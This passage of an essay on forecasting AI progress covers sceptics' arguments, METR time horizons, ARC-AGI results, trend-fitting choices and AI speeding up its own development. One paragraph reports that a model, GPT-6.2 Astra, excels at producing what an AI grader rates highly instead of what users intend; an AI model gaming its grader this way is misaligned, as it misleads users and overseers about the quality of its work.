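He also objected to extending exponential trends indefinitely. A baby that doubles its weight in four months will not keep growing at that rate. Energy, chips or formally checkable problems could likewise run short and slow AI progress. The comparison is a fair objection to projecting a trend for decades, but it doesn't help a forecaster judge whether growth will slow next year or in 2032. Paediatricians know when babies' growth slows because they have weighed millions of them, and forecasters have no comparable record for AI.

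ShellBench supports his point about reliability. Its testers ran each task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra, the top scorer, succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks. A system with a 79% chance of success on every attempt would succeed all three times on about half of them (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). About a tenth of the attempts that produced a broadly correct result also broke at least one safety requirement.

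Marcus's examples of what AI cannot do have changed as systems have improved. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), he dismissed a prediction that within a year AI would do reasonably well at most messy intellectual tasks longer than an hour. He said AI failed even at circling the r's in "strawberry". A year later his example was watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly. His underlying complaint is the same, but the later task is much more demanding.

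#### LeCun on language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta to found a company that is building an alternative to language models. He accepts that language models are useful but argues that they cannot lead to human-level intelligence, because they lack a model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan by predicting the results of their actions.

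Part of LeCun's case compares the data that children and language models learn from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through sight alone. The text used to train a large language model contains about as much data and would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. He concludes that text leaves out most of what children learn about how things behave. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that learns to predict what will happen next in an abstract form, ignoring details such as the movement of every leaf.

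LeCun has also argued that a model that writes one token at a time will drift into error. If each token has an independent probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer is right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is almost never right.

The formula is correct, but its assumptions don't fit current systems. Reasoning models often write tens of thousands of tokens, notice mistakes along the way and still reach the right answer. If a model corrects 99% of its errors, e falls to 0.001% and an answer of 10,000 tokens is right about 90% of the time. LeCun's argument about data has held up better, although developers now also train models on images and video. It applies most strongly to robotics and other physical work, and is weak evidence about whether a system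 will be able to draft contracts in 2029.

#### Karpathy on missing abilities

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI development at Tesla, expects current methods to go much further than LeCun does. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that human-level AI was still about a decade away because agents could not yet use computers well enough, handle every kind of input or remember what someone had taught them. He expected researchers to solve these problems, but thought it would take them years.

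At Tesla, Karpathy saw how long it takes to turn a demonstration into a product. By his account, each additional "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. Those steps are nearly equal in log-odds (2.4 and 2.3), so his rule describes steady progress towards a distant target and gives no reason to expect a plateau. A forecaster can ask how many nines the job needs and how long the last one took.

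Karpathy has already changed his mind about one limitation. In the October interview, he said that coding agents had been little help with nanochat, his compact program for training a chatbot, because its code was too unlike what they had seen before. In February 2026 he wrote on X that coding agents had basically started working in December. His earlier judgement was probably accurate when he made it, but it went out of date in about two months. The improvement in coding agents did not affect his point about memory.

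### The case for expecting limitations to fall

Confident claims about what AI cannot do have a poor record. In 1965 Dreyfus noted that no program could play even amateur chess, and two years later a program beat him. In 2022 LeCun said that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that pushing a table moves an object on it. GPT-4 answered such questions easily a year later. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a D on his midterm exam and bet that no AI would reliably get As on his exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A about two months later.

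Forecasters who expect fast progress have also underestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. In March, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed that the year-end figure would pass 100 hours. She noted that Opus 4.6 had at least once solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, but had solved only four of them reliably.

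These cases show that limitations can disappear quickly, but they don't show how often this happens, because people collect the claims that results have overturned and rarely record the correct claims that some task would stay out of reach. For example, a sceptic in the 1960s who said that no robot would be tidying ordinary homes by 2020 would have been right.

#### Aschenbrenner on removing obstacles

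Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that models often have abilities that practical obstacles prevent them from using. He called removing these obstacles "unhobbling". For example, early chatbots had to answer hard mathematics problems immediately, and their results improved greatly when developers let them work through the steps. Tools, longer memory and training to follow instructions removed other obstacles.

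He estimated that growth in computing power and better algorithms each roughly tripled the effective computing power behind the best models every year, for a combined factor of about ten. Gains from unhobbling came on top of that. He pointed out that models in 2024 could make good use of only a few minutes of thinking, and asked what they would do with months. He considered it strikingly plausible that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher.

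His prediction about thinking time was largely right. OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months after the essay, and longer reasoning has been a main source of progress since. But it is easier to recognise an obstacle after someone has removed it than to know in advance that an obstacle is all that is causing a failure. A system that fails at choosing research topics may have the ability but be blocked from using it, or it may lack the ability. Unhobbling also cannot provide a permit or a fact that nobody recorded.

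#### Gains across unlike tasks

Scores on different kinds of tasks have tended to rise together, which suggests that limitations are not mostly separate flaws and that progress on one is evidence about others. In a July 2025 comparison, METR found that time horizons were growing at broadly similar rates in software, mathematics, science questions and computer use, even though the horizons differed enormously in length. Growth was slower in self-driving.

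That comparison relies mostly on benchmarks with checkable answers, so OpenAI's internal record is a useful complement. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are gains of 1.05 and 1.28 in log-odds within seven months, on work that no outsider had prepared as a test. The figures depend on OpenAI's own estimates and on what its staff chose to delegate, but they are good evidence that progress extends beyond benchmarks.

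### The ARC-AGI tests as a dated series

The ARC-AGI tests are useful for comparing the two views because their designers looked for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with games that have no instructions. ARC Prize published the results below. The ARC-AGI-3 results are from its Standard harness, because Astra's score depends heavily on which harness is used.

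| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 3% |
| July 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Grok 4 | 16% |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 | 53% |
| February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best system at launch | under 1% |
| Mid-2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

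Systems took about five years to pass 60% on ARC-AGI-1, which appeared in 2019. They took 11 months on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. A forecast that treated the launch scores as lasting limits would have been wrong for all three benchmarks.

Sceptics can point out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% on one test of inferring unfamiliar rules in February 2026, but no system reached 1% on the next test, ARC-AGI-3, in March. Most of the systems' gains did not carry over to the new format. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, since ARC-AGI-3 penalises players for using more actions than people need. Developers also had public games to practise on before September.

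Based on the series, forecasters should expect rapid improvement on a published test where scores are low. If systems are then given an unfamiliar kind of problem, forecasters should expect a much lower first score than on the old kind, even if people find the two kinds similar.

### Four tests for a limitation

The most informative evidence about whether a limitation will last is the trend in its failure rate across successive models. The comparison needs at least three models, all tested on the same version of the test with the same harness. It should use failure rates or log-odds, because a drop from 40% to 20% to 10% is steady progress even though critics can find new failures in each model. If the rate has stayed flat while models grew much larger, a lack of scale is probably not the cause of the limitation.

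The unreliability that Marcus writes about is decreasing. METR's 80% time horizon was 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and just over three hours for Mythos Preview about half a year later, although METR revised its test in between. Time horizons at 95% or 99%, which Marcus most wants, have not been measured. A new model can also be worse than earlier ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra often fails to work out what the user wants, a problem he had thought was solved.

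The forecaster should then check whether the improvement holds on new variants of the task. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new school mathematics problems to match a popular benchmark. Some families of models scored several points lower on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models scored about the same on both, so their old scores had been a fair sign of ability.

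A claim that a limitation will last also needs a mechanism that explains why, and a good mechanism makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. LeCun's formula implied that long answers would nearly always fail, but reasoning models showed that its simple form was wrong. Marcus's explanation implies that gains will be largest where a formal procedure can check the answer. The objection that a model "doesn't really understand" leads to no specific prediction, so it should hardly change a forecast.

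The forecaster should ask what result the person making a claim would accept as disproving it. Marcus answers this question well. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet on human-level AI by 2029 and named five tasks, including following a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. In May 2026 he predicted that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete paid freelance projects. The best system had scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025, so his prediction allowed for a large improvement. Optimists should face the same question. Aschenbrenner's forecast, for example, will have failed if AI cannot do a researcher's job by the end of 2027.

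### Judgement without fast feedback

Many researchers now name judgement as the limitation most likely to last, and the reason to expect this is clearer than for other limitations. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Judgement is harder to train this way. A program can check a piece of code in seconds, but it may take a year to find out whether a research topic was a good choice, and experts may still disagree.

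The same mechanism makes progress look broader than it is. METR observes that developers can turn anything a program can grade into a training exercise, so automatically graded tests tend to overstate performance on real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that automatic scoring makes tasks less open-ended and less dependent on value judgements. According to a March 2026 study summarised in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

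METR's report of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, directly addressed models' judgement. In one task, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Accounts of the first result differ in emphasis. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports more narrowly that none was good enough for METR to use. Both report that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These statements can all be true if METR set the bar below the standard it requires for its own research. Both accounts draw on coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. A forecaster who relied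 on only one of these findings would miss either the year of improvement or the fact that METR had no use for the designs.

By the trend test, evaluation design has therefore improved, but the evidence covers one year and uses a coarse scale. The accounts give no comparable trend for philosophical arguments, and there is little evidence on fresh variants. Faisal writes that METR has few judgement tasks, and METR's Matt Putz told *MIT Technology Review* that such tasks are much harder to study and quantify.

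The mechanism is plausible but can't be the whole explanation. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) breaks down the results by type of work for August to October. Agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones, but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. OpenAI also reports a 25% success rate for writing the code that runs models for users. If checkability alone decided success, agents should do better on code than on communication. The communication tasks may have been shorter, or staff may have accepted a mediocre message more readily than mediocre code. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested several simple explanations of where models do well and found little or no support for any, which its author attributes mostly to the limits of the data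 and method.

Instead of using automatic checks, developers can also pay experts to rate answers or have another model grade them against written criteria. But Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended.

To test whether AI systems still design worse evaluations than people do, a forecaster could ask METR's staff to review evaluations from both without knowing which is which. If the staff chose to use both kinds at about the same rate, the limitation would be gone. A weaker test is whether, by November 2027, the staff will have judged at least one AI-designed evaluation good enough to use.

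A forecast can include uncertainty about the cause of a limitation. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 35% chance that the remaining problem is mainly scale or elicitation, a 50% chance that it is the training method, and a 15% chance that it is something deeper. If the chances of success by the deadline in those cases are 95%, 60% and 20%, the forecast is 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.20, or about 66%. All six inputs are judgements, but writing them down shows where two forecasters disagree. The year's improvement supports a figure above one half for this undemanding question, but not one nearly as high for parity with human designers, which requires consistently good work.

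### Learning on the job

New employees are often of little use for the first few months, then become valuable by learning from their mistakes. Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, that language models lack this ability. He compared working with one to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after a single mistake and giving the next student written notes. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes were. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does, in any office work.

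Training sets a model's parameters, which then normally stay fixed while people use it, so anything it learns during a job has to fit in the text it can currently read or in notes it can retrieve. Developers could keep training the model on each customer's work, but neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, and customers may not want their data used that way.

Evidence on the trend is good for learning over short periods and almost absent for learning over long ones. ARC-AGI-3 requires a system to learn an unfamiliar game by playing it, and scores rose rapidly within months. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning available helped a great deal, so part of this limitation was poor elicitation. But each game lasts only one session, so the scores don't measure learning over longer periods. METR's time horizons don't measure it either, because its tasks require no previous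 knowledge of a particular project. The difference in performance between outside contractors and maintainers on repairs to METR's own software suggests how much that knowledge can help.

Aschenbrenner expected developers to get around the problem by letting models read a company's documents and messages, as a new employee does. Cotra describes how manager agents might instead assign other agents the shorter pieces that usually make up a year-long software project, and keep records good enough that no single agent has to remember the whole project. She doubts this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from a sense of the whole that task lists don't capture, and because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Still, she thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

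In a fair test, one agent would do a hundred consecutive jobs at the same firm, keeping whatever notes it chose. On the last twenty jobs, testers would compare it with a fresh copy that had only the firm's original documents, and with a person hired the day the agent started. Patel's claim would be doubtful if the experienced agent beat the fresh copy by about as much as the person had improved. Nobody has published such results for successive models, so forecasters have no trend to extrapolate.

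For the next year or two, a forecaster should assume that agents will learn mainly through documents and notes. This limitation is minor in work with good written records, such as software maintenance, but serious where the important knowledge comes from watching colleagues and clients. The assumption is much weaker over five years, because several developers are working on the limitation and a new training method could remove it with little warning. A five-year forecast should therefore have an interval wide enough to include both outcomes.

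## Projecting improvement from past trends

Once a forecaster has concluded that ordinary progress will remove a limitation, they need to estimate when. Most forecasters do this by fitting a line to past results and extending it. The estimate depends heavily on which past results they include.

### Formulas for extending a trend

If a time horizon doubles every D days, its length after t days is

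H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/D)

where H0 is the horizon at the start. With a doubling time of 100 days, a two-hour horizon becomes four hours after 100 days and eight hours after 200.

METR compared this exponential curve with others for models released between 2019 and March 2025. A straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date, both fitted much worse. METR also decided against a logistic curve, which eventually levels off. The early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the data, but a ceiling may still exist.

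For a success rate p, the forecaster extends a straight line in log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + k × t

Here a is the log-odds at the start and k is the gain per unit of time. A rise from 2% to 4% takes the odds from 0.0204 to 0.0417, which multiplies them by 2.04 and adds 0.71 to the log-odds. The same multiplication would take a system from 10% to about 18.5%, from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%. If faulty tasks limit the possible score to c, the forecaster should replace 1 − p with c − p, so that the projection levels off at c.

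OpenAI's figures for its research agents show both the use and the limits of this method. In October 2026, the agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. If both rates kept rising as fast in log-odds as they had since March, they would reach about 87% in December 2027. Straight lines through the percentages would give 92% for the shorter tasks and 79% for the longer ones by then, and an impossible 115% for the shorter tasks by July 2028. But the log-odds lines cross in December 2027 and then predict more success on the longer tasks, which is implausible. Each line is based on only two readings, too few to support a projection that far ahead.

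The third method combines many benchmarks into one index. Ho and colleagues give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope α. They choose the values that best reproduce the known scores s under the formula

ln(s / (1 − s)) = α × (C − d)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. In data on 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the best models' capability rose by an estimated 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When capability rises steadily, the log-odds of scores on every benchmark rise steadily too, so a forecaster can project scores on a benchmark that has only a few results of its own.

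The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method on a different scale. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, Epoch AI puts growth at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon, which would imply doubling times of about 130 and 111 days.

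An index can predict the general level of AI better than it can predict the score on a particular test. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a benchmark that uses images. They also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Forecasts for those benchmarks will therefore tend to predict high scores too late.

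### The choice of fitting window

In January 2026 METR re-estimated 14 models' time horizons with an enlarged set of tasks. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. METR fitted the trend over three periods and got three very different doubling times. For each doubling time, the table shows the projected horizon at the end of 2026, 402 days after the model's release, and when the horizon would reach one working month.

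| Models included | Doubling time | Doublings in 402 days | Horizon at end of 2026 | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 2.05 | 22 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 3.07 | 45 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 4.54 | 124 hours | February 2027 |

All three rows use the same model, formula and series of measurements. They differ only in the first year of data, which changes the result by a factor of 5.6. The gap between the fastest and slowest projections doubles every 161 days, so over five years it would exceed a factor of 2,500. Forecasts of dates diverge more slowly, with the same two projections reaching a working month about 18 months apart.

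Most other choices in the analysis affect the slope much less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change would put the middle projection between 37 and 57 hours, a much narrower range than the table's.

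The horizons themselves were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error matters a great deal for judging what a system can do, but less for predicting METR's next published figure, which would contain it too.

### Cotra's forecast, her revision and the November results

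On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast METR's longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra thought growth might recently have become faster, so she set her median higher, at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

Growth from a 320-minute horizon to 24 hours implies a doubling time of 185 days, and growth to 40 hours implies 138 days. She therefore gave only about a one-in-five chance that the doubling time would be shorter than 138 days. Two weeks later METR published its new fits, and the two that used only recent models both had doubling times shorter than 138 days.

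Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, when the three trends in the table would have predicted between 7 and 9, but the confidence interval for its result was too wide to rule out any of them. Cotra also considered that agents had written a web browser and a C compiler outside METR's tests. Both were precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. In March she revised her forecast to over 100 hours, close to the projection from the fastest trend. If her January forecast was lognormal, it implied only about a 1% chance of that outcome.

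METR's update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, found that capabilities were still improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that progress on checkable tasks was still exponential, and that the doubling time on METR's earlier plot was four months. Extrapolating at that rate from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes gives about 53 hours at the end of 2026. This is above the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and about half of her March figure.

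Naam cites a chart by Benjamin Todd which suggests that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This is consistent with the middle trend in the table, which would give 36 hours on the date of METR's update. Todd converted an index of benchmark scores into hours, so his chart is a rough check, not a new measurement. On this evidence, Cotra's January median was probably too low and her March revision may have been too high.

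### Choosing a window or mixing several

A long window averages out noise. If models appear at a steady rate and scatter equally around the trend line, the standard error of the slope is proportional to T^(−3/2), where T is the length of the window. The standard error from a two-year window would then be about 6.5 times as large as from a seven-year window. The real difference is smaller because developers have released more models recently.

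But a long window gives the wrong answer if the pace has really changed. A forecaster should trust a recent acceleration more if it has a known cause that will still operate during the forecast period. The likely cause here is the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, which OpenAI first released in September 2024. Developers began by using little computing power for this kind of training, so they could increase it much faster than their total computing power. They can't keep doing so once this training takes up a large share of the total. The recent trend therefore deserves more weight in a forecast for next year than in one for 2031.

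The forecaster can also test the choice of window on old data. To do this, they fit a trend to each window of the results available at the start of 2024, project it a year ahead, check which projection came closer, and repeat the test from other starting dates. They should fix the window lengths before looking at the outcomes, since some window will always fit the past well by luck.

These checks rarely show which window to use, so it is usually better to weight each window. The next table uses invented weights and places a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 around each projection. This gives the actual horizon about a two-thirds chance of falling within a factor of 1.65 of that projection.

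| Models included | Weight | Chance of over 40 hours at end of 2026 | Chance of over 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 30% | 12% | 0.1% |
| Since 2023 | 40% | 59% | 5% |
| Since 2024 | 30% | 99% | 67% |
| Weighted mixture | | 57% | 22% |

A forecaster who picked one window would call a horizon over 40 hours either unlikely or almost certain, depending on the window. The mixture gives 57%, which better reflects what anyone knew in January 2026. It is important to average the probabilities and not just the projected hours, because an average of the hours would hide how far apart the trends are.

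When a new result arrives, a forecaster multiplies each trend's weight by how likely the result was under that trend, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. After the 12-hour result for Opus 4.6, the weights become 23%, 39% and 38%. That one noisy measurement raises the fastest trend's weight by eight percentage points, so a forecaster relying on it alone should have moved much less than Cotra did. Forecasters can also choose weights that are too cautious, as Todd found when he placed forecasts halfway between the old trend and the recent one.

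### Biological Anchors

A forecast can use a sensible method and still give a poor date if one growth rate is wrong. Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report of 2020 put artificial general intelligence in the 2050s. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system from five reference points, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, and averaged them by weight. She then estimated how fast developers' effective computing power would grow, which is the computation they can afford multiplied by how efficiently their algorithms use it. The waiting time follows from

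years = log(computation needed / computation available) / log(yearly growth factor)

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of this held up. Progress did come largely from more computing power, and Cotra's estimates of developers' spending and the price of computation were close to the actual figures. She did not account for training runs getting longer, but her largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI later estimated 200%, or a tripling.

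With computing power growing 3.6-fold a year, a 30% yearly improvement in algorithms gives 4.7-fold yearly growth in effective computing power, and a yearly tripling gives about 10.7-fold growth. If the computation needed were a trillion times what was available, the wait would be 18 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

Cotra's main source for algorithmic progress was a study of six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. The computation needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress, because researchers can directly optimize for a narrow benchmark but not for a broad ability that nobody has built yet. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about a third of her error and the study for the rest. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and later research found that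 algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the ways to reduce computation.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The claim that her date was about twenty years too late is provisional, since it compares her forecast with what people expect now. The error in algorithmic progress is better established, and it shows why a forecaster should recalculate the date with a high and a low value for each growth rate. Doing so identifies the rate that affects the date most, which deserves the most research.

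### Why a trend may bend upward

Any fitted trend assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue at a similar pace. AI could break that assumption by speeding up its own development. The most detailed evidence is METR's November 2026 study, which found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on Anthropic's own index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about 15 interviews and work equivalent to two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

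METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed most of it to AI assistance.

The critics' main objection is that the data may contain a single jump. Luisa Rodriguez, who discussed the study on the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord gets a speed-up of only 1.4. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) similarly separated the jump from the slope and got 1.63.

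The distinction between a steeper slope and a one-time jump matters because only the steeper slope adds extra points every year. dprkay reads METR's recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. The table uses the five-point rule to convert each reading into growth in the time horizon, though the rule may not hold exactly on Anthropic's index.

| Reading | Speed relative to before | Points in the next year | Growth in time horizon |
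|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting acceleration | 1.0 | 15 | 8-fold |
| Ord | 1.4 | 21 | 19-fold |
| dprkay | 1.63 | 25 | 31-fold |
| METR | 1.9 | 29 | 56-fold |

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the scores were the main part of METR's case left after Anthropic's redactions, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

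According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra also called for far more concrete evidence. Because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see, though this doesn't make the conclusion wrong. Anthropic later supported the finding. It had defined a threshold at which AI would compress two years of progress into one, and Rodriguez reports that the company said in its stock-market filing that it has now crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible that the company's July models had crossed it. These statements are not independent of the study, because both organisations were looking at largely the same internal data.

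The baseline may also exaggerate the speed-up. According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. The speed-up is also smaller across all developers' models than across Anthropic's alone. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that the company tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do. Naam thinks much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with competitors. A forecast of the best system from any company should therefore assume a smaller acceleration than a forecast for Anthropic.

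The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a different explanation. According to Naam's summary, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to account for much of the acceleration, though they don't establish how much came from AI. This need not contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute, because companies also spend on experiments, staff and data. An acceleration caused by spending will last only as long as spending keeps rising fast enough, whereas if AI caused it, better models could make the next ones arrive even sooner.

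To see how much that feedback could matter, suppose the first doubling takes 130.8 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. After 402 days, a horizon that began at 320 minutes would be about 60 hours, compared with 45 without feedback. After three years it would have doubled 17 times instead of 8. The formula gives an infinite horizon after 1,308 days, or about three and a half years, so something must slow the growth before then. If each doubling is only 5% shorter than the last, the formula reaches infinity after about seven years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz warns that small changes in acceleration can shift the predicted dates dramatically. In a one-year forecast, feedback of this size matters less than the choice of window, but over three years or more it can matter more than everything else in the calculation.

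Time horizons could also rise faster if agents learn to divide long projects among themselves, as Cotra suggests. Systems that can reliably do two weeks' work might then quickly manage much longer projects.

Forecasters who apply a speed-up to a recent trend can count the same acceleration twice. A line fitted to results since 2024 already includes some of AI's contribution to research, so multiplying its slope by 1.9 would add that contribution again. Forecasters can avoid this by starting from a trend fitted to the years before the speed-up began.

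### Why a trend may bend downward

The computing power used for the largest training run can't grow 3.6-fold a year forever, because companies have to pay for it. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, spending on the largest run would have to grow about 2.6-fold a year. If that run costs $1 billion today, the largest run in five years would cost about $112 billion. Companies could sustain that only if revenue or investment grew almost as quickly.

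If spending stopped growing, computing power would increase only 1.4-fold a year under the same assumption. With algorithms still tripling in efficiency, effective computing power would grow 4.2-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold. If time horizons kept their past relationship to effective computing power, a doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to about 216. The slowdown could be worse, because researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

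Power stations, grid connections and chip factories take years to build, so shortages can slow even developers with plenty of cash. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold Anthropic back within 12 months, but it was not confident because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Supply limits are therefore a stronger reason to lower a forecast for 2030 than one for 2027.

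Developers or governments may also slow progress deliberately. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed. Past trends include no long industry-wide halt, so forecasters have to estimate the chance of one separately.

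A complete halt of 90 days would delay every later milestone by 90 days. With a doubling time of 131 days, it would leave the horizon on any later date 38% shorter than without the halt. A lasting slowdown would eventually shorten the horizon more. If the doubling time lengthened from 131 to 196 days for two years, the horizon at the end would be less than a third as long as without the slowdown. If a pause covered only releases, developers could keep improving their models privately. Public results would stall and then jump, and a forecaster who mistook the gap for a technical plateau would expect too little from the next release.

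## From test results to automated work

A projected test score is a forecast of capability. To forecast automation from it, a forecaster has to ask how much of the job resembles the test, how reliable the work must be, and how much human time the system will still require. A forecast for a whole industry must also account for firms that will not have adopted the system by the forecast date.

Suppose a forecaster projects that by 2029 a system will pass 95% of a set of tests on matching invoices to orders. The table converts this pass rate into hours saved for a typical accounts office that does 100 hours of work a week. All the inputs are invented.

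| Step | Assumption | Hours remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Task mix | Matching invoices takes 40 of the 100 hours; the rest goes on phone calls, queries and disputes | 40 |
| Reliability | The system is reliable enough on routine invoices, which take 30 of those hours | 30 |
| Checking | Staff spend 6 hours instructing the system and checking samples | 24 |
| Adoption | 40% of offices use the system this way by 2029 | 9.6 on average |

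The system performs exactly as projected, yet it saves less than a tenth of the industry's hours. A higher test score would save more hours only if it made the system reliable enough to handle more of the invoices. It therefore makes sense to find the weakest of the four assumptions before refining the projection.

### Reliability over many steps

Most jobs consist of several steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If a system succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ, as in LeCun's formula for long answers. At 95% per step, it completes 20 steps about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

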